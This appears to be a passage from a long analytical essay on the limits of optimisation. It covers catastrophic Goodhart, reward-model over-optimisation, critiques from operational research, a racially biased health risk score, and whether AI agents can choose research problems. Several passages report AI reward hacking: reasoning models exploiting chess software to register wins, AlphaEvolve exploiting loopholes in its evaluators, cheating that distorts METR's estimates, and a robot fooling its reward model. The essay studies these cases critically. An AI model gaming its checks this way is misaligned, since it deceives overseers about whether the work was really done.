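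Suppose errors greater than t occur once in t² outputs in the original model. Errors above 10,000 then occur once in 100 million outputs. If training makes them occur once in 1,000 outputs, the average reward rises by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.01, because the model behaves normally 99.9% of the time. Making errors above a million occur once in 100,000 outputs would give the same gain with a divergence of about 0.00015. If the frequency of large errors fell exponentially, as e⁻ᵗ, the same gain would require a divergence of about 10 in both cases.

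With heavy-tailed errors, a model can earn a very high average reward without becoming more useful, even if it hardly departs from its normal behaviour. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. But they also prove that if the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty can make the expected true value as large as one likes.

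Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models, one small and one medium-sized, to find out whether the error in a reward is light-tailed or heavy-tailed in practice. In one test, the rewards for 16,000 answers from an ordinary chat model were roughly normally distributed, which means they had light tails. Another test, on random text, was ambiguous. These results are mildly encouraging, but they concern the total reward rather than the error, and future reward models may behave differently. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that error and true value are independent in practice. A developer can rule out catastrophic Goodhart by capping the reward, but the proxy could still fail in other ways.

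### What experiments have found

Gao and colleagues produced the best-known measurements of over-optimisation in 2022. They used one reward model's score, which they called the gold score, to represent the goal. They then trained other reward models to imitate the first and optimised language models against these proxies. As a language model moved away from its original behaviour, its gold score rose at first, then fell while its proxy score continued to rise. Gao and colleagues could describe the curves with simple formulas, but they warned against extrapolating. Their language models weren't powerful enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and the formulas might fail for models that were.

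Other experiments from that period suggest that over-optimisation is common but not universal. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2022 study that built faulty proxies for nine settings and found reward hacking in five of them. In some cases the true reward rose along with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed.

Language models have since become capable of the manipulation that Gao and colleagues left out. In a 2025 experiment, researchers instructed models to win against a chess program. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 often registered wins by exploiting flaws in the software after inferring that they couldn't win legally. The same year, Georgiev and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to a range of mathematical problems and found that it exploited loopholes in their evaluators.

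Cheating also makes capabilities harder to measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (June 2026) put it at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. METR did not consider these figures robust. Counting a dishonest success as a success can only lengthen the estimate, while counting it as a failure can only shorten it and ignores the possibility that the model might have been able to do the task honestly. The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, so the scoring rule affects the estimate more than most differences between models would.

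These cases show that capable systems exploit faulty measures, but not how often. Some exploits may go undetected, and a model has an unusually strong reason to cheat when it plays a chess program it can't beat honestly.

### Can anyone locate the breaking point in advance?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers of general-purpose AI can't know beforehand when further optimisation will become harmful. Nobody can write down human preferences as a mathematical function, so training always uses a proxy. Whether stronger optimisation helps or harms depends on how often the gap between proxy and goal takes extreme values, compared with how often the goal itself does. Maier and colleagues say that nobody can work this out without a formula for the goal. They conclude that AI development needs a principled limit on optimisation.

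The argument is convincing for an optimiser with access only to the proxy. Nothing in the recommendation system's score marked the row where utility peaked. But people can often judge results even if they can't write a formula for what makes them good. The designers could survey users every month, compare the answers with the score, and stop optimising when the two diverge. They would detect the divergence shortly after it began, which is soon enough for a ranking that engineers can reverse. It isn't soon enough for the irreversible loss of control over AI that Maier and colleagues fear, although that outcome depends on a further, disputed assumption that strongly optimised systems will tend to resist correction.

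Checking samples has limits even when mistakes are reversible. If a type of harmful output occurs once in a million, a test of 16,000 outputs has a 98% chance of missing it, and further optimisation may then make it common. The sudden collapses that Skalse and colleagues describe would also leave little time to react. Gao and colleagues' formulas might predict the peak from earlier results, but only if later models behave like earlier ones.

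The claim doesn't apply to every use of optimisation. When AlphaEvolve searched for a matrix method with fewer multiplications, its users wanted to reduce the number of multiplications itself, and mathematicians could check that the method was correct. Maier and colleagues confine their conclusion to general-purpose AI and acknowledge that the theorems they rely on cover only particular families of distributions. They argue that the harmful regime is a plausible default because a proxy leaves many aspects of human preference unconstrained. They have no measurements of the gap itself, and the limited evidence from Kwa and colleagues suggests that its tails may be light.

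Proposed remedies include stopping training early to leave a safety margin and restricting what a model can represent. But setting either limit requires some idea of where the danger begins. Without that, nobody can tell whether a limit is too loose to prevent harm or so strict that it sacrifices useful progress unnecessarily.

### Improving the objective

Defenders of optimisation can reply that people don't have to write an objective once and then maximise it without limit. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) surveys research on limiting how strongly a system optimises and on learning better objectives from people. Several of these methods address specific failures described above.

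In inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and other colleagues proposed in 2017, the machine treats the stated reward as evidence about the goal. It asks which goals would have led a sensible designer to write that reward for the situations she had in mind:

P(goal | stated reward) ∝ P(stated reward | goal, situations considered) × P(goal)

Suppose a designer tests a delivery robot on dry roads and rewards it for short journeys, and the robot later meets a patch of ice. An ordinary optimiser drives across because the reward includes no penalty for ice. A robot using inverse reward design takes into account that the designer would have written the same reward whether or not she minded ice, because her test roads had none. The missing penalty therefore doesn't change the robot's initial belief about ice. If it began with an even chance that crossing ice would reduce the true reward by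 10, the expected loss is 5, and a detour that reduces the reward by 1 is worthwhile. If the test roads had been icy, the missing penalty would have been evidence that the designer didn't mind ice.

This approach reduces the damage from features that the designer overlooked, as long as the robot can recognise them and has considered that they might matter. The approach also needs a realistic account of how designers make mistakes. A robot that treats everything unfamiliar as dangerous may take so many detours that it delivers nothing.

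Learning a reward from feedback, as in RLHF, helps when people can recognise good results but can't define them. For example, they can compare two summaries of an article without having a formula for a good one. The learned reward is still a proxy, with errors from limited data and the judges' biases. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead got a high score from its reward model by placing itself between the object and the camera. They suggest using learned rewards as training aids rather than as specifications to maximise.

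Further feedback can correct some of these errors. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method which guarantees that the policy obtained by maximising the repaired reward won't beat a reference policy on that reward while doing worse on the true one. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the guarantee covers only two policies, which is a finite set. The guarantee is useful if the reference policy is already acceptable, but it doesn't exclude reward hacking among other policies or show that the optimised policy is close to the best available.

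Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse what happens when people revise the objective as the world changes. In the recommendation example, revenue and engagement were the right attributes to count at first, because they were scarce. Once all four attributes reached 5, the designers should have stopped or counted something else. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people who keep updating the objective to cover whatever currently matters most can gain at every step, until the attributes matter equally. This requires that the machine change the world slowly compared with how often people review it, not waste resources, and leave people able to change its objective. If it may waste resources, the only plan that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off at once.

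They also consider a machine that leaves every omitted attribute unchanged. Any increase in a suitably chosen objective is then a real gain, and if the objective is also revised regularly, the machine eventually reaches the best possible state. But the machine would have to protect many things that nobody has listed. Revision has a milder version of this problem. When mathematicians repair an evaluator after AlphaEvolve exploits it, they close the loophole they found, but a stronger optimiser may find another.

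Stopping early limits the damage from loopholes that nobody has found. It works best with a check that the optimiser can't influence, such as a panel of people who judge samples without seeing the proxy score. Suppose a developer saves ten versions of a model during training and keeps the one the panel likes best. If the versions are equally good and the panel's errors are independent, the winner will look better than it is by about 1.5 times the standard error of the panel's verdicts. The developer can correct for this by asking a second panel to judge only the winner. Stopping early also gives up whatever further training would have achieved if the proxy had continued to track the goal. Quantilisers, a form of satisficing, instead limit optimisation by choosing at random among options that score well.

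## What is left out when a situation is made into a model

A search can't find an option the planner never listed, and a drawback can't affect the answer if the objective has no term for it. These omissions happen before any optimiser runs, so a better optimiser can't correct them. Stopping early, or choosing at random among good options, limits how far a machine optimises its objective, but doesn't restore what the model left out.

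### Problems cut out of a mess

Russell Ackoff, a pioneer of operational research, made this complaint about his own field. The field began in Britain in the late 1930s, when scientists started advising the armed forces on tactics, and later spread to business and government. In *The Future of Operational Research is Past*, Ackoff (1979) argued that its methods were becoming less and less appropriate, and blamed its concept of optimisation and its pursuit of objectivity. Two years earlier he had published "Optimization + objectivity = opt out", which *Paradigm Change in Operations Research* lists among the texts of a thirty-year debate.

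Ackoff started from the view that managers face systems of changing problems that affect one another, which he called messes, rather than separate problems. An analyst gets a problem by extracting it from a mess. Ackoff concluded that managers "do not solve problems, they manage messes", in a passage reproduced by WIST, a collection of quotations.

*Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) uses an example to show why extraction matters. A transit authority has to set a road toll and decide whether to reserve a lane for carpools. The table gives illustrative scores for how well traffic would flow.

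| | No carpool lane | One carpool lane |
|---|---|---|
| Low toll | 10 | 8 |
| High toll | 7 | 14 |

Suppose the city starts with a low toll and no carpool lane, which scores 10. The team in charge of tolls takes the lanes as given and keeps the toll low, because raising it would reduce the score to 7. The team in charge of lanes takes the toll as given and doesn't reserve a carpool lane, because doing so would reduce the score to 8. Each team has found the optimum of its own problem, but the city scores 4 points less than it would under the best policy, a high toll with a carpool lane. The two work only together, because the toll encourages people to share cars and the lane rewards them for it.

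A model that included both decisions would yield the better policy, so the example isn't an argument against optimisation itself. But tolls also affect bus fares, house prices and where shops open. The analyst has to leave some effects out, so she finds the optimum of only the part she models.

In *The futures of OR*, Pidd (2001) reports that Ackoff accused practitioners of choosing and distorting situations so that their favourite techniques would apply. Ackoff also objected to what he called "predict and prepare", forecasting the future and then planning for it as if nobody could change it. For example, a bus company might forecast how many people will travel and design the cheapest timetable for that number, although a better timetable would attract more passengers.

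In a 1972 speech quoted in his INFORMS obituary (2009), Ackoff accused his colleagues of murdering messes by reducing them to problems, problems by reducing them to models, and models by excessive exposure to mathematics. By 1979 he considered American operational research "dead even though it has yet to be buried" (Niiniluoto, 1984, *Paradigms and problem-solving in operations research*).

*Problems of Quantitative Models in Large Management Information Systems*, a response from within the field, conceded that operational researchers knew about messes but kept inserting their models into them. Looking back after two decades, Pidd thought Ackoff was right that new strategic problems needed a different approach, but probably wrong to imply that highly mathematical methods would have little strategic use, because companies had since adopted large optimisation models to adjust their prices.

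### Wicked problems

Social planners had faced a similar difficulty. In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) called many of the planners' problems "wicked", in contrast to "tame" ones such as a chess puzzle or an equation.

A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, so planners have no agreed feasible set or objective. Suppose the children in a city eat badly. One official blames food prices, another blames low wages, and a third blames the hours that parents work. Each diagnosis suggests a different remedy and a different list of options. Stigler's linear program would help the first official but be of little use to the third.

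A wicked problem also has no stopping rule. The simplex method stops once it reaches an optimum. A planner who works on children's diets can always do more, and usually stops because time or money runs out. She has no final test of success either, since a school-meals policy keeps having effects long after anyone stops measuring them.

Rittel and Webber concluded that nobody can sensibly call an answer to a social problem optimal "unless severe qualifications are imposed first". Stigler imposed such qualifications by asking only what nutrients cost, so his question had an answer. Wicked problems also contain tame ones. Once a council has decided which schools will serve hot meals, for example, a computer can find the shortest delivery route. Calling a problem wicked doesn't show which parts of it are tame, so planners have to work that out case by case.

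### Inaccurate models and the choice of objective

Carissimo and Korecki trace the limits of optimisation to the parts of its definition. One part is the model, M, which may misrepresent the situation. They contrast physics, where some predictions match experiments to 12 decimal places, with studies of success in life, where researchers regard a correlation above 0.5 with IQ as strong. A correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation. Social systems are also open, meaning that causes outside the model affect them. A bank that scores borrowers, for instance, may have no data on the factory closure that will put one of them out of work.

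Optimisation techniques run as smoothly on a bad model as on a good one, so a smooth run doesn't show that the model is good. More computing power may not help. Carissimo and Korecki cite a 2017 proof that people can't optimise some classes of function by learning a model from data and then treating it as exact, because the data don't contain enough information.

Carissimo and Korecki argue that even if everything in nature is a kind of computation, so that a perfect model must exist in principle, some computations have no shortcut, and the only way to find out what they will do is to run them. A search with a deadline may therefore miss behaviour that appears later. This is correct, but it has little bearing on ordinary uses of optimisation. AlphaEvolve's formula for assigning jobs to machines saved computing capacity even though the simulator used to find it was only a model. Users need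 to know how much inaccuracy they can tolerate, which the argument doesn't establish.

Another limit is that somebody has to choose the objective, f. To optimise that choice, they would need a second objective for comparing the candidates, and then a third for choosing the second. Carissimo and Korecki give the example of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces. It is attractive as a national objective because it puts very different activities on one scale. They quote Robert F. Kennedy's 1968 complaint that it measures everything "except that which makes life worthwhile". An economist can calculate which policy would raise GDP most, but the calculation can't establish that a government should want to maximise GDP.

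### When a decision changes the system

Optimising can also alter the situation the model describes. In another example from Carissimo and Korecki, someone looks for the heaviest fish in an aquarium by taking each one out and weighing it. The search changes the fishes' weights, because some swim in agitation, some defecate and others eat from stress.

A model can leave out how people respond to its use. When American universities use scores on a standardised exam, the SAT, to find the best students, applicants study for the format of the test, and those who can afford tutors have an advantage. The scores then partly measure wealth, although the formula for calculating them hasn't changed. Such feedback overlaps with the gaming of proxies, but it can mislead a decision-maker even when nobody is trying to raise a score.

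Laufer and colleagues discuss PredPol, a commercial program that used past crime data to recommend where police should patrol. Critics accused it of amplifying historical biases, and later studies modelled how this could happen. In a simple version, two districts have equal crime and share one patrol. Each day the police send the patrol to the district with more recorded crimes, and it records one crime there and none in the other. If the records start at 11 and 10, they stand at 111 and 10 after 100 days, and collecting more data in the same way widens the gap.

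Residents also report crimes, which would weaken this effect in a real city. Still, the example shows how a sequence of decisions can go wrong even though each one is sensible given the available data. The police could correct the data by sometimes patrolling districts at random, but that looks wasteful to anyone who judges each day's decision separately.

### Values in the wrong part of the model

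Laufer and colleagues identify six kinds of neglect that arise as people model a situation, measure it, compute an answer and apply it. One is drawing the model's boundaries badly, which includes neglecting feedback and interactions between decisions. Another, which they call misspecifying values, is leaving something that matters out of the model or putting it in the wrong place.

A shirt company might choose the cheapest cloth supplier using a model that leaves out how dangerous the supplier's factory is. The model is the same whether the company didn't know about the danger or knew and ignored it, so anyone who wants to assign blame needs evidence from elsewhere.

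Even when planners include a value, treating it as a constraint may give it little influence. Suppose a city requires 20 of the 100 flats in a new building to have controlled rents. A developer who maximises profit will include exactly 20 rent-controlled flats if a twenty-first would reduce profit by even one euro. A city can also let private bus companies maximise profit while guaranteeing some service to poorer districts, or have a public agency maximise access within a budget. Both arrangements account for access and money, but they can produce very different bus networks.

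Treating a value as the objective can be just as mistaken. A car is safest when nobody drives it, so a manufacturer that claims to put safety above everything can't mean it literally. Safety works better here as a constraint, provided that somebody reviews the required level as technology improves.

### People outside the model

An analyst who writes a single objective treats an organisation like one person with one set of interests. Laufer and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a board deciding how to use a company's earnings, which might aim to please investors and pay dividends, but might spend more on wages if it included union members. Some staff-planning models similarly assume that managers can allocate workers' time freely. A worker can't express an objection to that assumption by changing any number in the model.

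People outside the organisation may have even less influence. Economists call harms and benefits to third parties externalities. A family downstream from a factory may suffer from its pollution without knowing the cause, let alone being able to negotiate with the owners.

In *Rethinking Optimization*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025) propose a way to include externalities in the calculation. An analyst starts with the original problem, then lists everyone it affects and works out whether an omission came from ignorance, error or a focus on the short term. She quantifies the effect and looks for feedback. Finally, she decides whether to deal with the effect in daily operations, rules, monitoring or long-term planning.

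One example is a company that gives employees fixed times to use the water cooler so that they spend less time queuing. The schedule also prevents informal conversations, in which people share ideas and build trust. The proposed fix adds a term to the objective for each pair of employees, so that a schedule scores worse if the two have different times and better if they meet.

Suppose two colleagues would wait a total of one minute if they went at the same time and not at all if they went separately. Under the original objective, it is best for them to go separately. Now suppose the company loses three minutes of work if they miss each other and saves five if they meet. The net time lost is 0 + 3 = 3 minutes if they go separately and 1 − 5 = −4 minutes if they go together, so under the new objective it is best for them to go together.

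The repair needs information about every pair of employees, and a firm with 100 employees has 4,950 pairs. It also counts conversations only for their effects on the firm, such as new ideas, even though Nokhiz and colleagues list employees as outsiders who want companionship and good relationships. The schedule will therefore keep apart two friends who enjoy talking but never say anything useful to the firm.

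Nokhiz and colleagues also consider a company that selects job applicants using data on past hiring. They add a constraint, based on an American guideline, that each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. If the highest rate is 10%, the others must be at least 8%. For a sales campaign that pursues quick revenue, they add a term that counts the company's profit and the customers' gains and subtracts harm to others. Somebody has to choose the weight on that term, and a small enough weight leaves the campaign almost unchanged.

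Nokhiz and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't settle conflicts of values, such as whether saving an hour of road construction justifies displacing a household, and that finding everyone affected remains difficult. Their method makes an omission easier to correct once somebody has noticed it, but the people most likely to notice often have no part in writing the model. Pluralist methods include ways to involve them.

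### Health spending as a measure of health need

The best-known case of mismeasurement comes from American health care. Health systems run programmes that give extra care to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so many systems use a computer-generated risk score to decide whom to consider. Laufer and colleagues put the number of Americans scored this way at 200 million a year. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of one widely used algorithm. Its designers had trained it to predict the future cost of each patient's care, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

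That assumption holds in general, but spending also depends on access to care. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that white patients are more likely to seek treatment, and so incur higher costs, than equally sick patients from racial minorities. The algorithm therefore gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients. Obermeyer's team calculated that without this bias, the share of extra help going to Black patients would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%, a result also reported in *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*.

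The algorithm met its objective. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* reports that it predicted costs equally well for both groups. Suppose that two patients are equally ill and that full treatment for either would cost $10,000 a year. One receives all of it, but the other struggles to get appointments and receives only $7,000 worth. If the programme considers patients with predicted costs above $8,000, even a perfect prediction excludes the second patient, and she can be included only if the algorithm predicts something other than cost.

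Obermeyer's team had the algorithm's inputs, outputs and objective, so they could examine alternative targets, such as the number of active chronic conditions and the costs that better care might have avoided. Switching from spending to a more direct measure of need made the scores fairer and more accurate, and the team later developed a corrected algorithm. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the findings concern one algorithm at one academic medical centre and may not apply elsewhere. The replacement target is also imperfect, because doctors can't record conditions in people they never see.

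The case changed how researchers check such systems. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* asks users whether the quantity a model predicts is an appropriate stand-in for patients' needs or outcomes. Researchers also developed AEquity, a method they say can identify the least biased target from a small sample of records. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* includes responses from an insurer or other payer that said it used algorithms in almost every aspect of its business, and from a clinical or professional body that called for more information about which algorithms were in use.

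Random errors in measurement cause a different problem. Harry Markowitz devised a method for choosing investments that best balance risk and expected return. Laufer and colleagues report that in practice it did worse than human decisions, and worse even than investing equal amounts in everything. The assets with the highest estimated returns tended to be those with the largest errors, so the method favoured them, as the optimiser's curse would predict. More accurate data would help these investors, but more accurate spending figures would not have helped the patient who couldn't get an appointment.

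### What the word "optimal" guarantees

When a problem is too hard to solve exactly, people often solve an easier version of it. This is harmless if they can say how far their answer might be from the best one. Suppose a company has to move 10 tonnes of goods in vans that carry 4 tonnes and cost €100 each. If it could hire fractions of a van, the cheapest plan would use 2.5 vans and cost €250. Allowing fractions can only lower the minimum, so no plan that uses whole vans can cost less than €250. Three vans cost €300, so the company knows that this plan is at most 20% above the minimum.

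The fractional plan is what mathematicians call a relaxation. It gives a useful bound but can't serve as a plan, because two vans would leave 2 tonnes behind. Laufer and colleagues worry about organisations that solve a relaxed problem, or use an approximate method without a known limit on its error, and still call the result optimal. They say this is not true of most academic research, but suspect it is more common in private companies under pressure to finish quickly.

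A plan isn't justified just because it is the exact optimum. The same software can find the best or the worst plan, depending on whether someone types "maximise" or "minimise". A manager who has already decided to close a branch can rule out alternatives and adjust the objective until closure is the optimum. Laufer and colleagues consider it a mistake to call a policy optimal without saying which decision and goal it is optimal for.

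According to Pidd, analysts who believe their answer must be correct treat anyone who disagrees as irrational and see their remaining task as persuading others to accept the plan. Staff who know about something the model omitted then have little chance of getting it included, and the plan often fails.

### What informal decisions leave out

Decisions made without a model also leave things out. A doctor who chooses patients for extra care from memory will tend to think of those she sees often, so she may overlook the same people the spending algorithm missed. She may also be unable to say how she weighed one patient's needs against another's. The health-cost study doesn't show that unaided doctors would have chosen better.

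The health-cost study also supports the argument from openness, because Obermeyer's team could trace the bias to one line of the specification, and programmers could change that line for every patient at once. If hundreds of doctors had made the same mistake, someone would have had to persuade each of them to change. This is a strong reply to critics of optimisation, but it depends on having access to the objective, and Laufer and colleagues quote the study's remark that such access was unusual.

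Access isn't enough if people ask the wrong question. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the spending algorithm would have passed conventional checks, because cost is easy to measure and the predictions were reliable. An auditor also had to ask whether cost was a fair substitute for need among people with unequal access to care. That question came from knowledge of American health care that isn't in the model. Recht's requirement that the people concerned accept the mathematical solution would give patients a chance to raise that question.

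### Structuring a problem before modelling it

Another answer to Ackoff came from Tomlinson (1981), who pointed out in *Some dangerous misconceptions* that operational research had some of its most spectacular successes between 1937 and 1945, when it had no standard techniques to apply. He thought the field dealt with real situations that people didn't fully understand, and that analysts should tackle them with knowledge from any source. If so, Ackoff's complaint describes a departure from good practice. Pidd notes that Ackoff was aiming mainly at American academics, and that British practitioners surveyed in the 1980s reported little explicit use of the traditional mathematical techniques.

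Ackoff wanted to replace "predict and prepare" with "design and invent". He recommended that people at every level of an organisation plan together and continuously, with analysts helping them instead of planning for them. He called this interactive planning, and it seems not to have spread far under that name. British researchers had more success with a group of related methods known as soft operational research, which help people discuss what the problem is before anyone models it.

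In Peter Checkland's soft systems methodology, participants write short descriptions of the same activity from different points of view. Each description names who benefits or suffers, who does the work, what the activity changes, what outlook makes it worthwhile, who could shut it down, and what outside limits it faces.

Pidd looks at the Operational Research Society, of which he was president, from different points of view. Seen as a provider of services, the society should measure its success by how many members it has and how satisfied they are. Seen as a group of evangelists, it should try to increase the use of operational research in organisations, whether or not anybody joins. Each view leads to a different objective, and an analyst who began with membership figures would have chosen the first without noticing. Pidd thinks the society may need to combine these roles, with the emphasis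 changing over time.

These methods reduce the risk of optimising the wrong thing, but the evidence for them is limited. Pidd relies on informal reports that academics and practitioners have adopted them, which doesn't show that they lead to better decisions. The results also depend on who attends. If the managers at the water-cooler company had drawn up these descriptions without inviting any employees, they might still have seen the problem only as a queue.

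### Which costs come from optimising

Most of the problems in these cases would arise with any model. A police chief who puts pins in a map and sends patrols to the thickest cluster creates the same feedback as PredPol. A budget or a forecast can omit pollution, and a nurse who ranks patients by last year's bills will overlook those who couldn't get treatment. Someone who decides case by case also has to choose what to value, but she can change her mind when a new consideration appears, while a fixed objective stays the same until somebody rewrites it.

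Optimisation also tends to pick the options the model is most wrong about. Laufer and colleagues mention a delivery company that assumes its lorries always travel the same distance on a gallon of fuel. Suppose it assumes 10 miles per gallon and compares a 100-mile motorway route with a 95-mile route through towns. The model predicts 10 gallons for the motorway and 9.5 for the towns, so the company chooses the towns. If lorries get only 8 miles per gallon in traffic, that route takes 11.9 gallons. An accountant could use the same assumption to estimate the company's total fuel bill and be only slightly wrong, because most routes aren't extreme. As with the optimiser's curse, an optimiser is more exposed to the error because it searches for routes that seem to need unusually little fuel.

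Another drawback of optimising is that the developer builds only the minimum number of rent-controlled flats, when one content with a reasonable profit might have built more. People also give an answer more authority because it is the optimal result of a computer calculation. Organisations could reduce these problems by searching less hard or by presenting several good plans instead of one.

The health-cost case needs a different remedy. A programme that accepted the first patients whose predicted spending passed some threshold, rather than those with the highest scores, would still have missed people who were ill and couldn't get treatment.

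## Choosing the problem, and searching without an objective

The researchers who replaced predicted spending with a better measure of need already knew what the health programme was for, but scientists often start without such a clear purpose. They may not know which observations belong together or what would count as explaining them, so they have no objective to optimise. Even after they choose a goal, scoring each attempt by how close it comes can lead the search to a dead end.

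### The easy and hard problems of science

Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence for Science*, divide research into two kinds of work. The "easy problem" is to solve an optimisation problem that a scientist has already specified, including its inputs, its outputs and a way to compare the outputs with the truth. This can take a great deal of engineering, and they call it easy only because it is clear from the start what to optimise. The "hard problem" is to decide what to specify. A scientist has to settle which phenomena a theory should explain and which existing knowledge it should respect.

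Scientists usually revisit these questions as they work. They start on a problem, find that their theory contradicts itself or could explain more than they expected, and change the problem. Battleday and Gershman think this happens in everyday research as well as in scientific revolutions, because even a first-year graduate student has to work out what to study. They also attribute much of AlphaFold's success to a change of problem, since its developers set aside how a protein folds and predicted only its final shape.

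### Two routes to oxygen

In the 18th century, chemists thought that a heated metal gave off an inflammable substance, phlogiston, and left a residue called calx. But lead gets heavier when it is slowly heated, which is hard to explain if it is losing a substance. In 1774 Joseph Priestley heated the calx of mercury and collected a gas in which things burned unusually well. Antoine Lavoisier later named the gas oxygen and concluded that it enters a metal when calx forms.

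Donald Rose and Pat Langley wrote a program, STAHLp, to model this discovery. They gave it two beliefs:

- Mercury consists of calx of mercury and phlogiston.
- Calx of mercury turns into mercury and oxygen.

The program then reasons as follows:

1. It replaces "mercury" in the second belief with the components listed in the first. Calx now turns into calx, phlogiston and oxygen.
2. It cancels the calx on both sides, so that nothing at all turns into phlogiston and oxygen.
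3. Since this is impossible, it traces the error back and looks for the repair that disturbs the fewest other beliefs. It adds oxygen to the mercury in the first belief, so that mercury and oxygen together become calx and phlogiston.

Phlogiston is still there, but oxygen now enters the metal. Battleday and Gershman object that Rose and Langley had done the difficult part by choosing those two beliefs. Most chemists in continental Europe did not think that air could take part in a reaction, so they could not have listed "oxygen" as an ingredient. They weighed solids and liquids but usually not the surrounding air. Many also believed that substances could dissipate into nothing, so they weren't alarmed when a reaction's weights didn't balance.

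By modern figures, 100 g of mercury takes up about 8 g of oxygen as it turns into calx. A chemist who weighs only the solid sees 100 g become 108 g and can't account for the difference. If she seals the vessel and measures the air too, she finds that the air has lost 8 g. Lavoisier had to count air as a chemical substance before he could look for equations in which the weights on both sides match. He measured how much air each reaction absorbed or released, built equipment to find the densities of different airs, and used those densities to convert volumes into weights.

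The two beliefs were also a small selection from a confusing body of evidence. STAHLp might have reached a different conclusion if its inputs had included the fact that nitrous acid poured on mercury gives off coloured fumes. Many experiments on metals other than lead had shown no clear gain in weight.

A more recent program, AI Feynman, searches for formulas that fit a table of measurements. It can recover Newton's law of gravity, but its table already includes the gravitational constant, along with the masses and positions of two objects. Newton had to propose that such a constant existed and that the law needed no other quantities.

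### Whether choosing a problem is also a search

Herbert Simon held that scientific discovery is ordinary problem solving applied to unusual problems. He thought a scientist searches through hypotheses much as a chess player searches through moves, and programs like STAHLp implement this idea. Battleday and Gershman reply that Simon described how scientists solve a problem once they have a representation of it, but not how they arrive at that representation or the objective.

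A defender of Simon could answer that choosing a problem is also a search, through a larger space. STAHLp's tidy inputs show that its programmers chose the problem, but that doesn't prove a program couldn't choose one. *Problem Learning* (Zhang, 2021) proposes a program that would search a space of possible problems for valid and ethical ones, for instance by combining, generalising or splitting problems that people have already defined. It would also learn how to judge the solutions.

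It is hard to specify what would make one problem score higher than another. A chemist deciding whether to study the weight of air or the colour of fumes needs some idea of which matters more. Battleday and Gershman say that taste, usefulness and the interests of other scientists all influence this choice. An objective for choosing problems would have to account for all three, and someone would have to choose that objective too.

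But scientists have no formula for importance either. They learn from supervisors and colleagues which questions are worth asking, and Battleday and Gershman suggest training machines in a similar way, through instruction, reading and examples. The taste a machine learned would be a proxy and, like other proxies, could fail if a powerful search optimised for it too hard. Still, if it led the machine to some worthwhile problems, that would show that people aren't the only ones who can solve the hard problem.

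### Who chose the questions in 2026

In 2024 Battleday and Gershman wrote that humans were still the only intelligent system able to solve the hard problem. They already knew of a possible exception, the AI Scientist, a system of language models that proposed its own ideas, tested them and wrote papers. But people had supplied its starting code and the aim of reducing a model's error, and its ideas were mostly modest recombinations of techniques that had worked before. AI systems have improved a lot since then, so their claim needs to be checked against newer evidence.

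OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's researchers choose the tasks, set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. High-level planning accounts for a minimal share of what the agents write. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI was measuring its own products, but it had little reason to understate how much the agents decide for themselves.

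AI systems now solve mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026, reports solutions or substantial progress on ten long-standing open problems. Mathematicians had posed the problems, and OpenAI chose to try its model on them. Willison (2026) points out that the company didn't say how many others it had tried without success. OpenAI released a much larger set of manuscripts in October, but we can't tell from the number of answers who chose the questions. Leading mathematicians also wrote the problems in First Proof, a test described in OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). One expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* concluded that universities should teach students more about formulating problems and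 less about completing proofs.

Anthropic left its model somewhat more choice in a project on cryptography. According to Willison, the company spent $100,000 on a search for weaknesses, and its prompts told the model to look for hard findings and avoid easy ones. People chose the subject and the standard, and the model apparently had to find where the weaknesses were.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect that the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble the data it was designed for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and a further budget for computing. The papers' authors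 had chosen the questions, but the agents had to choose the hypotheses, data and experiments. These authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

The human experts rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents could propose sensible directions, since their early hypotheses resembled the authors' own first ideas. They were much worse at deciding what to do next. The agent working on personas planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model that didn't work and concluded that no useful signals existed, which one reviewer called "a huge leap". AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the drafts and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to start again.

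In these failures, the agents struggled to recognise that the problem as currently framed was the wrong one and to go back and change it, which Battleday and Gershman consider central to the hard problem. Lack of technical skill doesn't explain the failures, because the agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired almost every fault in their computing environment. Nearly all the colleagues Kirgis and his team surveyed in advance had expected an agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't fix.

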